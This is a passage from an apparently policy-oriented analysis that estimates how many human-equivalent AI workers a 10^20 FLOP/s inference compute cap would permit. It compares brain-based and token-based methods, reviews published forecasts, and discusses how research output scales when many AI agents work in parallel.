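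The brain also does more than produce text. It controls a body, interprets what the eyes see and learns throughout the day, while a language model's weights normally stay fixed after release. Leaving out the parts of the brain that an office worker hardly needs wouldn't close the gap, since Carlsmith doubts that this would cut the requirement even tenfold. Adding learning to the model wouldn't close it either, because training roughly triples the arithmetic per token. A GPT-4 that learned from every token would need about 1.2 × 10^13 FLOP/s, only about 1% of the central brain figure.

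The brain figure may be too high for this kind of work. Eric Drexler, who studies advanced technologies, took programs that perform language tasks about as well as people and compared the computing power each needed with the share of the brain he thought the task used. A speech recogniser needed 10^9 FLOP/s for a task he thought used at least 0.1% of the brain, which implies at most 10^12 FLOP/s for the whole brain. A translation program needed 10^11 FLOP/s for a task he put at about 1%, which implies about 10^13. Both results are close to the token-based figure for GPT-4, but nobody can measure those shares of the brain well.

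The gap is smaller when the estimator counts finished work. On software tasks, GPT-5 needs between 3 × 10^12 and 1.7 × 10^14 FLOP/s to match one person's pace, and the top of that range is about a sixth of the central estimate for the brain, 10^15 FLOP/s. On harder tasks, such as the ARC-AGI puzzles when o3 first attempted them, a model can use more compute than that central estimate. Low compute per token therefore doesn't mean that models need less compute than a brain for everything a brain does.

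### When to use each method

The token method is better for language models because estimators can check its inputs against prices, benchmarks and timed tasks, and they have no such checks for the brain figure. It is also better for systems made from language models. An agent that runs several of them together, for example, still uses nearly all its compute to process tokens.

The brain method is more useful for future systems that are less like language models. A robot that learned continuously from its cameras and planned without words might produce no tokens to count. Byrnes expects that the first AI that can do everything people can won't be a language model, so he would divide the available compute by 10^14. Under the cap, that gives a million brain-equivalents.

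A brain-based count also suits a law meant to last for decades, because it doesn't change with each new model. The token method describes what AI can do with today's software, so new models can make its answer out of date within months. The brain shows that some fixed amount of computing is enough for full human ability, even if nobody knows the amount precisely.

But the brain method can't show when anyone will build such a system, or how efficient the first one will be. Researchers have had a map of the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986. When Carlsmith wrote his review, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm in a wide range of situations, even though simulating 302 neurons takes very little computing. The first system to match people at everything might need far more than 10^15 FLOP/s, just as o3 needed far more compute than later models with the same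 score.

Both methods count how many human-speed workers can run at the same time. Converting brain-equivalents into full-time employees therefore means multiplying by the same factor of 4.2, if the machines work all week and can do the whole job.

### Aguirre's match with brain estimates

Aguirre puts a human-speed thinker at 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s, and remarks in the same footnote that this matches rough estimates of the brain's capacity. The match doesn't make his figure more credible, because his range depends on the unit error and on counting a whole shared cluster as one thinker's hardware. The corrected figure for GPT-4 is below the lowest estimate in Carlsmith's range.

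A match between the two figures would have meant little, because Carlsmith's range spans a factor of 10,000, from 10^13 to 10^17. The figures also measure different things. Carlsmith's is an amount of compute that would probably be enough for everything a brain can do, while the other is the compute a particular model uses to write text.

The footnote includes a second coincidence. Running at 10^16 FLOP/s for 30 years takes about 10^25 FLOP, roughly the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-4. The two figures match only at the top of Aguirre's range. The 30-year total is 10^24 FLOP at the central brain figure, and between 10^22 and 10^26 across the whole range from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

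An estimator can still use 10^15 FLOP/s based on the brain research alone. This gives 100,000, which matches the top of Aguirre's range of 10,000 to 100,000 thinkers, but the 100,000 here are hypothetical systems that can do everything a brain does.

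## The full calculation for 10^20 FLOP/s

A cap of 10^20 FLOP/s of delivered compute allows about 100,000 brain-equivalents. With a model the size of GPT-5, it allows 20 to 140 million human-speed streams, or 0.6 to 36 million task-equivalent workers. The last range is the most useful for estimating labour, and its middle is about 5 million. If the cap counts peak compute, each of these numbers falls to 5–30% of its value.

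### From the cap to a number of workers

For a language model, the calculation has four steps:

1. If the cap counts peak compute, multiply it by the utilisation. If it counts delivered compute, leave it unchanged.
2. Divide by the FLOP per token to get tokens per second.
3. Divide by the tokens per second that one worker needs, which is 7 to 8.4 for a human-speed stream and 28 to 280 for a task-equivalent worker.
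4. Multiply by 4.2 to convert workers who never stop into full-time employees.

Suppose a model uses 245 billion FLOP per token, the middle of the range for GPT-5 when measured by ratio. A cap on delivered compute then allows 408 million tokens per second. That is enough for 4.6 million workers at 88 tokens per second each, the middle of the range for METR's software tasks. An 80% success rate and six minutes of human review per hour reduce this to 3.3 million workers, equivalent to 14 million full-time employees. If the cap instead applies to peak compute and the operator achieves OpenAI's utilisation of about 12%, it allows the equivalent of 1.7 million full-time employees.

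The table stops at the third step and leaves out failures and review, so its numbers are for workers running at the same time.

| Basis | FLOP per token | Tokens per second, delivered cap | Tokens per second, each worker | Workers, delivered cap | Workers, peak cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, central figure | — | — | — | 100,000 | 5,000 to 30,000 |
| Brain, full range | — | — | — | 1,000 to 10 million | 50 to 3 million |
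| GPT-4, streams | 560 billion | 180 million | 7 | 25 million | 1.3 to 7.7 million |
| GPT-5 size, streams | 100–600 billion | 170 million to 1 billion | 7–8.4 | 20 to 140 million | 1 to 43 million |
| GPT-5 size, tasks | 100–600 billion | 170 million to 1 billion | 28–280 | 0.6 to 36 million | 30,000 to 11 million |
| GPT-5.5, streams | 240–480 billion | 210 to 420 million | 7–8.4 | 25 to 60 million | 1.2 to 18 million |
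| GPT-5.5, tasks | 240–480 billion | 210 to 420 million | 28–280 | 0.75 to 15 million | 38,000 to 4.5 million |
| Kimi K2.6, streams | 64 billion | 1.6 billion | 7–8.4 | 190 to 220 million | 9 to 67 million |
| Largest model under the training cap, streams | 5.8 trillion | 17 million | 7 | 2.5 million | 120,000 to 740,000 |

The numbers in the peak column are correct only if the law counts operations at the precision the chips use. If the law rates chips at their 16-bit speed and the operator runs them at 8 bits, the chips can do twice as many operations as the law counts, and every number in that column doubles.

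The stream rows also assume that the model spends all its compute writing tokens. If it reads eight new prompt tokens for each token it writes, the cap allows only a ninth as many streams. The task rows may also leave out input, because the token counts for METR's tasks appear to cover only output. The office jobs that Nishball and colleagues priced provide a check, since their token counts include new input. Those jobs took 23 to 98 tokens per second of human work. Anthropic hasn't published the size of Opus, but if Opus 4.7 used as much compute per token as GPT-5, the cap would allow 1.7 to 43 million workers on such jobs, close to the range for METR's tasks.

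### What the 2026 models change

The price-based estimate for GPT-5.5 falls inside the range for GPT-5, so it narrows the range of worker counts without shifting it much. The GPT-5.5 task row assumes that the model needs as many tokens per task as GPT-5 did, but nobody has published a figure for GPT-5.5.

Kimi K2.6 allows the most streams because it has few active parameters. But the earlier Kimi K2 needed far more tokens per software problem than GPT-5, so much of this advantage probably disappears when output is measured in finished work. The table therefore has no task row for Kimi.

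Long contexts reduce all the 2026 figures, so an estimate for coding agents should divide the delivered-cap figures by at least two to account for attention.

If the cap is on peak compute, an estimator can use throughput per chip without estimating utilisation. About 40,000 B200s fit under the cap at 16-bit precision. At the rates Epoch AI modelled for Kimi K2.6, they would generate 236 million tokens per second with prompts of 8,000 tokens, enough for 28 million human-speed streams. With prompts of 128,000 tokens, they would generate 6 million tokens per second, enough for about 710,000 streams. SemiAnalysis measured roughly a quarter of the modelled rate for short prompts, which would reduce the 28 million streams to 7 million.

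These streams measure total output, and the number of separate conversations would be smaller. In Epoch AI's model, every user gets at least 35 tokens per second, about four times the speed of human thought. The same chips would therefore serve at most 6.7 million conversations with short prompts, or 170,000 with long ones.

### The largest model the training cap allows

Aguirre's proposal also limits training to 10^27 FLOP, which sets a rough minimum for the number of streams. A bigger model needs more compute per token, so the inference cap allows fewer copies of it, but the training cap limits how big the model can be.

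The usual way to find that size is a rule that researchers at DeepMind published in 2022 with a model called Chinchilla. It says that a developer gets the best model for a given amount of training compute by using about 20 training tokens per parameter. Training takes three times as much arithmetic per token as running the model, or 6 FLOP per parameter. For a dense model:

training FLOP = 6 × parameters × (20 × parameters) = 120 × parameters²

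Setting training compute equal to 10^27 FLOP gives a model with 2.9 trillion parameters, trained on 58 trillion tokens. Generating each token takes 5.8 trillion FLOP, about ten times as much as for GPT-4. The inference cap allows 17 million tokens per second, or 2.5 million streams at 7 tokens per second. If this model needed as many tokens per task as GPT-5, the same output would equal 62,000 to 620,000 task-equivalent workers, but a more capable model might need fewer tokens.

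Developers have good reason to train a smaller model, since one with fewer active parameters costs less to run for millions of people, even if it needs more training data to reach the same ability. With 300 billion active parameters, the most that Epoch AI considers likely for GPT-5, a developer could train on about 560 trillion tokens before reaching the training cap. The inference cap would then allow 24 million streams. A mixture-of-experts model can also grow in total size without using more compute per token. The figure of 2.5 million therefore describes a model that uses an unusually large amount of compute per token, and a company that wanted more workers could choose one that uses less.

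### Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI

Epoch AI's autumn 2025 estimate of OpenAI's digital workers applies almost directly to the 10^20 FLOP/s cap, because it assumes delivered compute of around 10^25 FLOP a day, or 1.16 × 10^20 FLOP/s.

Epoch AI began by estimating OpenAI's daily tokens in two ways. One, based on the hardware, divides 10^25 FLOP a day by 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token. This gives 17 to 100 trillion tokens a day, which Epoch AI rounds to 10 to 100 trillion.

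The other count used ChatGPT traffic:

1. Users sent 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, 5.8 times as many as a year earlier. At that rate of growth, the total would reach about 4 billion by September.
2. At an assumed average of 4,000 tokens per message, ChatGPT generates 16 trillion tokens a day.
3. Epoch AI assumed that developers using OpenAI's models through its programming interface add a quarter as many again, for a total of 20 trillion.

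Combining the two gave a median of about 19 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI compared this with Google's models, which reportedly processed 980 trillion tokens a month in July 2025, or about 32 trillion a day (Epoch AI gives 35 trillion). The comparison is loose because Google's figure may include prompts as well as output.

Producing 19 trillion tokens with 10^25 FLOP works out to about 530 billion FLOP per token, near the top of the range for GPT-5. GPT-5 may be that large, or OpenAI may use much of its compute to read prompts, which the traffic count leaves out.

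Epoch AI then converted tokens into workers, again in two ways. The estimate based on human thinking speed is about 80 million workers, and the estimate based on GPT-5's token use on METR's tasks is 2.4 to 24 million. The combined estimate has a median of 7 million workers and a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

The median is very close to 7.6 million, the geometric midpoint of the task-based range. The thinking-speed conversion therefore seems to have widened the interval more than it moved the median.

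Scaled down to exactly 10^20 FLOP/s, Epoch AI's estimate becomes 6 million workers, with an interval from 350,000 to 260 million. These workers have eight-hour days, so a third of them, or 2 million, run at the same time. The worked example above gave 4.6 million before accounting for failures and review. Almost all of the difference comes from compute per token, which was 245 billion FLOP in the example and is about 530 billion in Epoch AI's median case.

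Epoch AI calls its calculation speculative and notes that it ignores how fast each copy runs and doesn't model memory directly. A better estimate would add up the memory bandwidth of a company's chips as well as their FLOP/s.

The study also prices the labour on the tasks it covers. An hour of debugging by a software engineer costs $50 to $100, while the same work by GPT-5 would cost $1 to $10 at OpenAI's list price for output tokens. A company running workers up to the cap would therefore have a strong reason to keep them all busy, if it had enough suitable work.

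### Checking the comparison with the brain

Epoch AI compares its estimate of 7 million workers with the result of an older method, which divides compute by 10^15 FLOP/s, the central estimate for the brain. The older method gives about 100,000 workers for OpenAI, which Epoch AI describes as "around 500× smaller" than its own estimate.

The correct ratio is about 70, or 60 if the brain method's result is left unrounded at 116,000 workers. The published ratio of 500 would require an estimate of 50 to 60 million workers, which lies between Epoch AI's median and the 80 million it got from thinking speed. The 500 may be left over from an earlier draft.

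Even the ratio of 60 overstates the disagreement, because Epoch AI counts workers who work eight hours a day, while the 116,000 brain-equivalents run all day. If both counts use eight-hour days, the 116,000 brain-equivalents become about 350,000, and the ratio falls to 20.

A factor of 20 is small compared with the uncertainty in either estimate. Carlsmith's range for the brain spans a factor of 10,000, and Epoch AI's interval for workers spans a factor of 750. With eight-hour days, the brain-based figure of 350,000 workers is just below the bottom of Epoch AI's interval, and using the lower half of Carlsmith's range would raise it well into the interval.

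### Estimates that reuse training compute

Most other published estimates begin with the hardware that trained the model. A company that has just finished a training run still has the chips, and it can use them to run copies. Lukas Finnveden sets out the arithmetic in *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs*. Because training takes three times as much arithmetic per token:

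tokens per second = 3 × training tokens ÷ training time in seconds

The size of the model cancels out, because a larger model takes more compute to run but also more hardware to train. A cluster at Aguirre's inference cap takes 10^7 seconds to reach the training cap. Tripling the 58 trillion training tokens of the largest legal model and dividing by 10^7 gives 17 million tokens per second, the same as before.

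Training hardware is a reasonable proxy for inference hardware if companies split their compute about evenly between training and inference. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* concludes that they should, provided they can trade one for the other while keeping model performance the same. Training hardware is a poor proxy if a company can rent many more chips after training or must keep most of its cluster free for the next model.

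Tom Davidson used this method for GPT-4. He assumed 3 × 10^25 FLOP of training over about four months, which requires a cluster delivering 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s. At 10^12 FLOP per token and 10 tokens per second, the same cluster could run 300,000 copies. The 10^20 FLOP/s cap is 33 times larger, so it would allow 10 million copies. The table gives 25 million because Davidson assumed nearly twice as much compute per token and a faster human speed.

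Davidson also projected two later generations, each with ten times the parameters and ten times the training data of the one before. He expected 3 million copies of "GPT-5" and 30 million of "GPT-6", with clusters 100 and 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's. But under a fixed cap, his assumptions allow 1 million copies of GPT-5 and only 100,000 of GPT-6.

Finnveden's own estimate starts from the world's chips, which he put at 4 × 10^21 FLOP/s. He supposed that a quarter of them, or 10^21 FLOP/s, spent a year training one model, which would have 11 trillion parameters. At 50% utilisation, the chips used for training could then produce about 23 million tokens per second, enough for 2.3 million copies at 10 tokens per second each. The cap of 10^20 FLOP/s is a tenth of those chips' capacity, so it would allow 230,000 copies if it applied to peak compute and 460,000 if it applied to delivered compute.

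Holden Karnofsky reached a much larger figure, about 300 million copies running for a year, in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He assumed that the first human-level AI would take 10^30 FLOP to train and 10^14 FLOP/s to run, and that the training compute would then be used to run copies. His figure is so large mainly because the assumed training run is a thousand times Aguirre's training cap. At 10^14 FLOP/s each, the inference cap would allow 1 million copies.

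In *What will GPT-2030 look like* (2023), Jacob Steinhardt extrapolated from GPT-3, whose training compute was enough to run it for about 3,400 years at human speed. He expected a leading model in 2030 to take 10^28 FLOP to train, and estimated that this would be enough for 1.8 million years of work, with a range from 0.4 to 10 million. If training lasted 1.2 years, the cluster would deliver about 2.6 × 10^20 FLOP/s and could run 1.5 million copies at once at human speed. A cap of 10^20 FLOP/s would therefore allow about 570,000 copies.

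Steinhardt used the same 380 words per minute as Epoch AI, and described it as the speed of clipped inner speech in Korba's experiment, before participants expanded it. Epoch AI's figure probably comes from that experiment.

Steinhardt also thought Karnofsky's number was too high. When he scaled his own estimate up to a training run of 10^30 FLOP, he got 18 million years of work. They disagree about how much compute a model needs to run. Karnofsky used a fixed 10^14 FLOP/s, from an estimate related to the brain, while Steinhardt let the figure rise with the size of the training run, to about 1.8 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

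### Estimates based on future fleets

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that companies might run 100 million human-equivalents soon after building human-level AI. He assumed that the cost per token of the best models would stay roughly flat, and that a person thinks at 100 tokens per minute, or 1.7 per second. Applying both assumptions to the cap, with GPT-4's 560 billion FLOP per token, gives about 107 million human-equivalents. This is close to his published number only by coincidence, because he was describing future fleets, not a cap of this size. Much of the result comes from his low figure for human thinking speed. At Epoch AI's higher figure, the same output equals 21 million streams.

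AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading company will run about 1 million superintelligent copies at the end of 2027, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. These would equal 50 million human-speed copies and use 6% of the company's compute. If OpenAI's fleet tripled in both 2026 and 2027, it would reach about 16 million H100-equivalents, and 6% of the fleet would have a peak throughput about nine times the cap. On this rough extrapolation, the cap would allow 5 million human-speed copies, or about 100,000 at 50 times human speed.

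| Estimate | FLOP/s per human-speed copy | Copies at 10^20 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's assumptions, GPT-4 | 9 × 10^11 | 107 million |
| Davidson, GPT-4 | 10^13 | 10 million |
| AI 2027, peak compute | 2 × 10^13 | 5 million |
| Epoch AI, GPT-5 | 5 × 10^13 | 2 million |
| Karnofsky | 10^14 | 1 million |
| Steinhardt, model of 2030 | 1.8 × 10^14 | 570,000 |
| Finnveden, peak compute | 4 × 10^14 | 230,000 |
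| Davidson, projected GPT-6 | 10^15 | 100,000 |

The published counts run from 300,000 to 300 million, but much of that spread comes from writers assuming different amounts of hardware. For the same hardware, they mainly disagree about whether compute per token grows as models improve. So far it has grown much less than Davidson projected. His "GPT-5" would have used 10 trillion FLOP per token, and Epoch AI's estimate for the real one is 17 to 100 times lower. Aschenbrenner's assumption that compute per token stays flat fits GPT-4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 better.

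However, developers have also improved their models by having them write more tokens before answering, and none of the estimates based on training compute account for this. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* points out that fewer copies of a model can run at once if it depends on this extra compute. The compute needed per worker can therefore rise even when the compute per token stays flat. Epoch AI's estimate is the only one in the table that uses measured tokens per task, which is a good reason to prefer it for current models.

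Price-based estimates can also include those extra tokens. Milkweed put one worker at half an H100, so the roughly 100,000 H100s allowed under a cap on peak compute would run about 200,000 workers. The price of GPT-4-level output had fallen from about $40 to $0.10 per million tokens in less than two years, and he expected the cost of inference to keep falling by at least a factor of ten each year. At that rate, the 200,000 workers in 2025 would become 20 million by 2027. The decline in cost applies only to work that models can already do.

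### From a number of workers back to FLOP/s

A regulator may want to start with a number of workers and find the cap that would allow it. This takes one multiplication:

cap on delivered compute = number of workers × FLOP per token × tokens per second for each worker

| Basis | 1,000 workers | 100,000 workers | 1 million workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, central figure | 10^18 | 10^20 | 10^21 |
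| Largest model under the training cap, streams | 4 × 10^16 | 4 × 10^18 | 4 × 10^19 |
| GPT-4, streams | 4 × 10^15 | 4 × 10^17 | 4 × 10^18 |
| GPT-5 size, streams | 7 × 10^14 to 5 × 10^15 | 7 × 10^16 to 5 × 10^17 | 7 × 10^17 to 5 × 10^18 |
| GPT-5 size, tasks | 3 × 10^15 to 1.7 × 10^17 | 3 × 10^17 to 1.7 × 10^19 | 3 × 10^18 to 1.7 × 10^20 |

The lower end of each range is the cap that would limit the number of workers even if the model were as efficient as the estimates allow. Dividing this figure by the utilisation converts it to a cap on peak compute, which is 3 to 20 times higher. If the limit is stated in full-time employees, the figure should be divided by 4.2.

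At the rate OpenAI's hardware delivered compute in autumn 2025, 1,000 task-equivalent workers would need 12 to 700 H100s, or two to about 90 ordinary eight-chip servers. A hundred thousand workers would need 1,200 to 69,000 H100s, and a million would need 12,000 to 690,000. Aguirre's reporting threshold of 10^18 FLOP/s would be enough for 6,000 to 360,000 such workers if it counted delivered compute.

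## Judging what a group of AI workers can do together

A million AI workers do a million times as much as one worker if they work on separate jobs, but they speed up progress on a single research problem by much less than that. Economists usually allow for this by raising the number of researchers to a power below 1. At a power of 0.5, a million workers count as 1,000. A cap of 10^20 FLOP/s allows about 5 million task-equivalent workers, who count as about 2,200 at the same power. Researchers have barely begun to measure the power for AI workers, and the 2,200 figure changes by a factor of more than 200 across the values that forecasters commonly use.

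### The discount in growth economics

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) explains why research differs from ordinary production. A factory owner who doubles every input can make at least twice as many goods by repeating the same process. But if two research teams do the same work, they produce the same design, and the second copy is worth almost nothing. Extra researchers help only if they can divide the work, do the parts at the same time and combine the results.

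Growth models express this as:

effective research input = N^λ

N is the number of researchers, and λ (lambda) measures how well they work in parallel. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. At λ = 0.5, doubling the rate takes four times as many researchers.

Economists call the loss the stepping-on-toes effect. Their estimates vary so widely that the size of the effect was hard to judge, so Sequeira and Neves (2020) pooled the published results in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses an exponent of 0.75, and Tom Davidson's model of AI takeoff uses 0.7. Some forecasters prefer 0.4 or see evidence for values as low as 0.2. At 0.4, 1,000 researchers achieve only as much as one would at 16 times normal speed, which critics find too pessimistic.

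Historical growth alone can't determine λ, because the models contain a second unknown, β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. In a steadily growing economy, technology improves at λ ÷ β times the growth rate of research effort. With λ = 0.75, β = 2.4 and research effort growing 4% a year, technology improves by 1.25% a year, the rate that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* assumes. With the same growth in research effort, λ = 0.4 and β = 1.28 also give 1.25%.

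The next table shows how much the choice matters.

| Workers on one problem | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.7 | λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16 | 32 | 126 | 178 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 316 | 3,200 | 5,600 |
| 1 million | 250 | 1,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
| 5 million | 480 | 2,200 | 49,000 | 106,000 |

It is easy to misread these numbers. A million workers who count as 1,000 aren't equivalent to a laboratory with 1,000 staff, because the laboratory's own staff also get in one another's way. They are equivalent to one worker running 1,000 times as fast. To compare an AI group with a human team of equal skill, the estimator should divide the two headcounts before applying the power:

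relative speed = (AI workers ÷ human workers)^λ

At λ = 0.5, a million AI workers would therefore make progress about 32 times as fast as the laboratory with 1,000 staff, and 178 times as fast at λ = 0.75.

### Where the losses come from

"Stepping on toes" refers to the loss from duplicated effort, which already happens in very small groups of AI agents. Anthropic built a system in which a lead agent assigns web searches to several others. In one early version, the lead agent gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One agent looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains.

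Some steps also have to happen in order. Trammell gives the example of a robot factory that wants to double its productivity. However many engineers join the team, they can't do it in ten minutes, because they have to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times over. A standard formula in computing, Amdahl's law, shows the effect. If a share s of the work must happen in sequence and N workers can split the rest perfectly, then:

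speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ N)

If 5% of the work must be done in sequence, 100 workers finish about 17 times as fast as one, and a million workers finish about 20 times as fast. The power law with λ = 0.5 gives speedups of 10 and 1,000. The same value of λ can therefore underestimate the speedup from a small group and greatly overestimate it for a large one.

As a group grows, communication takes up more of its effort. Ten workers who all talk to one another form 45 pairs, and a million form about 500 billion. Managers reduce the number of conversations, but they have to summarise what each worker knows, which loses some of the information.

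Workers also wait for things outside the group. They can't speed up a training run, and a company's human reviewers can check only a limited amount of AI work in a day. In Anthropic's system, the lead agent waited for a whole set of searches to finish before continuing, so one slow search could delay the whole system.

Trammell argues that the usual growth models leave out a limit on the speed of progress. Under N^λ, enough researchers can produce any speed. He proposes that effective research input depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the tools and methods that let them work in parallel. Progress is therefore limited at any given moment, though better tools raise the limit. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* mentions a weaker version, in which AI workers take on the most easily divided tasks first, so λ falls as the workforce grows. On either view, values of λ based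 on human research are probably too high for millions of workers, unless AI workers coordinate much better than people.

### What experiments with AI agents have found

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that a group of agents scored 90.2% higher than Claude Opus 4 working alone on Anthropic's internal test of research questions. In the group, Opus 4 planned the research and gave parts of it to agents running Claude Sonnet 4, a cheaper model. When asked to name the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, the group divided up the companies and found the answers, while the single agent searched for them one after another and failed.

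The group also used more compute. Anthropic found that a single agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a group about 15 times as many, so a group uses nearly 4 times as many tokens as one agent. If that ratio held on the research test, the group scored about half as much per token as the single agent.

Much of the gain from using a group of agents may come from the extra tokens they use. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic concludes that groups work mainly because they help to spend enough tokens on a problem. It adds that groups are less suited to most coding tasks, because agents can work on fewer parts of them at the same time.

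For someone judging a compute cap, the more useful experiment gives the group and the single agent the same budget. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, did this with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, in 260 combinations of model, task and group design. They compared a single agent with four kinds of group:

- independent agents, whose answers the system simply joins together
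- a centralised group, in which a lead agent assigns the work and checks it
- a decentralised group, whose members debate until they agree
- a hybrid, with a lead agent and some discussion between members

The changes in this table are relative to the single agent's success rate, averaged over models.

| Test | Kind of work | Single agent's success rate | Worst group design | Best group design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
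| Finance-Agent | financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | finding information across websites | 32% | −35% | +9% |
| WorkBench | common office tasks | 63% | −11% | +6% |
| Terminal-Bench | jobs on a computer's command line | 34% | −19% | +2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | fixing software bugs | 52% | −15% | −2% |
| PlanCraft | making objects in Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −39% |

Across all six tests, the groups did 0.3% worse than the single agent on average. They did best on financial analysis, where one agent could read regulatory news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations. They did worst in Minecraft. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed six blocks and crafted the wall. A group split the recipe lookup, the inventory check and the crafting among three agents, though only the crafting needed any real work.

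Kim and colleagues suggest that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. This threshold predicted 94% of the results correctly on the two coding and command-line tests. However, the statistical effect behind it is only suggestive once they account for the small sample of six tests. A low single-agent success rate doesn't guarantee a benefit either, since groups gained little or nothing on BrowseComp-Plus and Terminal-Bench.

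Two features of the study limit what we can learn from it about a large AI workforce. First, the agents had an average of only 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. At the rate GPT-5 uses tokens on software tasks, that equals 17 seconds to 3 minutes of human work, so dividing the tokens among several agents leaves each with very little. A month-long project might leave far more room for teamwork. Second, the independent groups had no step for comparing their answers, which partly explains why they failed on 63% of tasks, compared with 53% for single agents.

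The comparison may favour the groups. The paper describes the token budgets as equal, but also treats the groups' extra turns (rounds of reasoning and response) as extra tokens, which would mean that the groups used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many. If so, the groups performed worse for a given amount of compute than the table suggests.

### Larger groups

Kim and colleagues also varied the size of the group from one agent to nine, using two of Google's models. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, performance peaked at seven agents and then fell. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, debating groups peaked earlier, and groups with a lead agent gained little beyond five. The number of turns grew faster than the group:

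turns = 2.72 × (agents + 0.5)^1.724

By this formula, ten agents would need about 157 turns in total, 22 times as many as the 7.2 that a single agent averaged. For a million agents, the formula would give about 60,000 turns per agent, which mostly shows that nobody could run a million agents as one discussion. An operator would have to divide them into small teams, and the experiment didn't test how well many teams work together.

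OpenAI's o3 test on ARC-AGI used far more copies, though they worked separately. Increasing the attempts per puzzle from 6 to 1,024 only about halved the failures. Puzzles with a single right answer are an unusually simple case, since the copies needed no plan for dividing the work.

Newer work does not show that groups are a safe default. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026), a preregistered study, notes that earlier rules for scaling groups came from tests without a user. When agents serve users, it places the burden of proof on anyone who proposes a group.

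None of these experiments gives a value of λ. A success rate can't rise above 100%, so it can't show whether a group makes progress 10 or 1,000 times as fast. As a better test, Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how much they raise the ceiling.

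### Why AI groups may lose less than human ones

People take years to train, and a new employee needs weeks or months to learn how a project works. A new copy of a model can start with everything an experienced copy has in its context. Copies can also share code, experiment records and results in a form others can use immediately. Trammell expects these advantages to produce a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together productively. He adds that AI researchers presumably won't leave to found competing companies, as human researchers do.

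Aguirre says superintelligent systems could form groups much larger and more effective than any group of people. If so, a λ taken from human research would be too low for them.

An operator can also avoid part of the discount by running fewer copies at a higher speed. A copy that thinks ten times as fast finishes its sequential steps sooner and doesn't need to coordinate with nine others. If each copy runs at s times human speed, the group's progress relative to one human-speed worker is:

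s × N^λ

The next table divides the same total output, equal to a million human-speed workers, in three ways.

| Speed of each copy | Number of copies | Progress at λ = 0.5 | Progress at λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| human speed | 1 million | 1,000 | 32,000 |
| 10 times | 100,000 | 3,200 | 56,000 |
| 50 times | 20,000 | 7,100 | 84,000 |

Whether speeding up the copies is worthwhile depends on how the law defines the cap. A token takes about the same arithmetic at any speed, so under a cap on delivered compute the operator can speed up the copies without using more of its allowance. It only has to buy more chips, which then spend more of their time idle. Under a cap on peak compute, chips count even when they are idle. In one configuration that SemiAnalysis measured, a tenfold increase in speed cut total output thirtyfold, which leaves about 1/300 as many copies. At λ = 0.5, that would reduce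 the group's progress by about 40%. It would increase progress only if λ were below about 0.4.

### Shared errors and outside bottlenecks

Identical copies are easy to coordinate, but they make the same mistakes. Trammell remarks that even if every copy of Claude Fable 5 were as clever as Einstein, a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

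Correlated errors limit how much accuracy an operator gains by averaging the estimates of many copies. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of 0.1, the average of even a million copies is no more accurate than the average of ten copies with independent errors.

Mixing different models in a group has limited benefit because the models often fail on the same problems, as they did in Bai and colleagues' software tests. Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixtures of models on BrowseComp-Plus. Mixed groups with a lead agent scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than groups using only the strong model. Mixed groups that debated scored 2 points higher, largely because of the stronger model in the mixture.

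Trammell thinks developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones, by giving copies extra training and letting them learn from different experience. But the teams would then lose some of their original advantage, because copies that have learned different things can no longer rely on having the same knowledge.

Better coordination also doesn't remove bottlenecks outside the group. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) draws on a result from growth economics that rapid progress in some tasks can't sustain overall growth while other essential tasks lag behind. If people still have to do those tasks, human speed limits overall progress. Running the copies faster makes each wait longer relative to their work. During a week-long laboratory experiment, a worker running at 50 times human speed could do about a year of human-speed work. Software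 research is less limited by such waits than biology, but it still depends on training runs and on chips to run them.

These objections lower the estimate of the group's output but don't make it small. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls it a strong assumption that hundreds of thousands or millions of artificial researchers would have a negligible effect on research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that if the number of effective researchers grew fivefold each year for a decade, technology would advance by more than 300 years' worth of normal progress, even with λ at 0.75. However, that calculation keeps λ constant while the workforce grows about ten-million-fold, and Trammell argues that we should not expect λ to stay constant over such a range.

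### Reporting the raw count and the discounted count

An estimate should always give the raw number of workers and a discounted number, and state the λ behind the discount. For the 10^20 FLOP/s cap on delivered compute, it could read:

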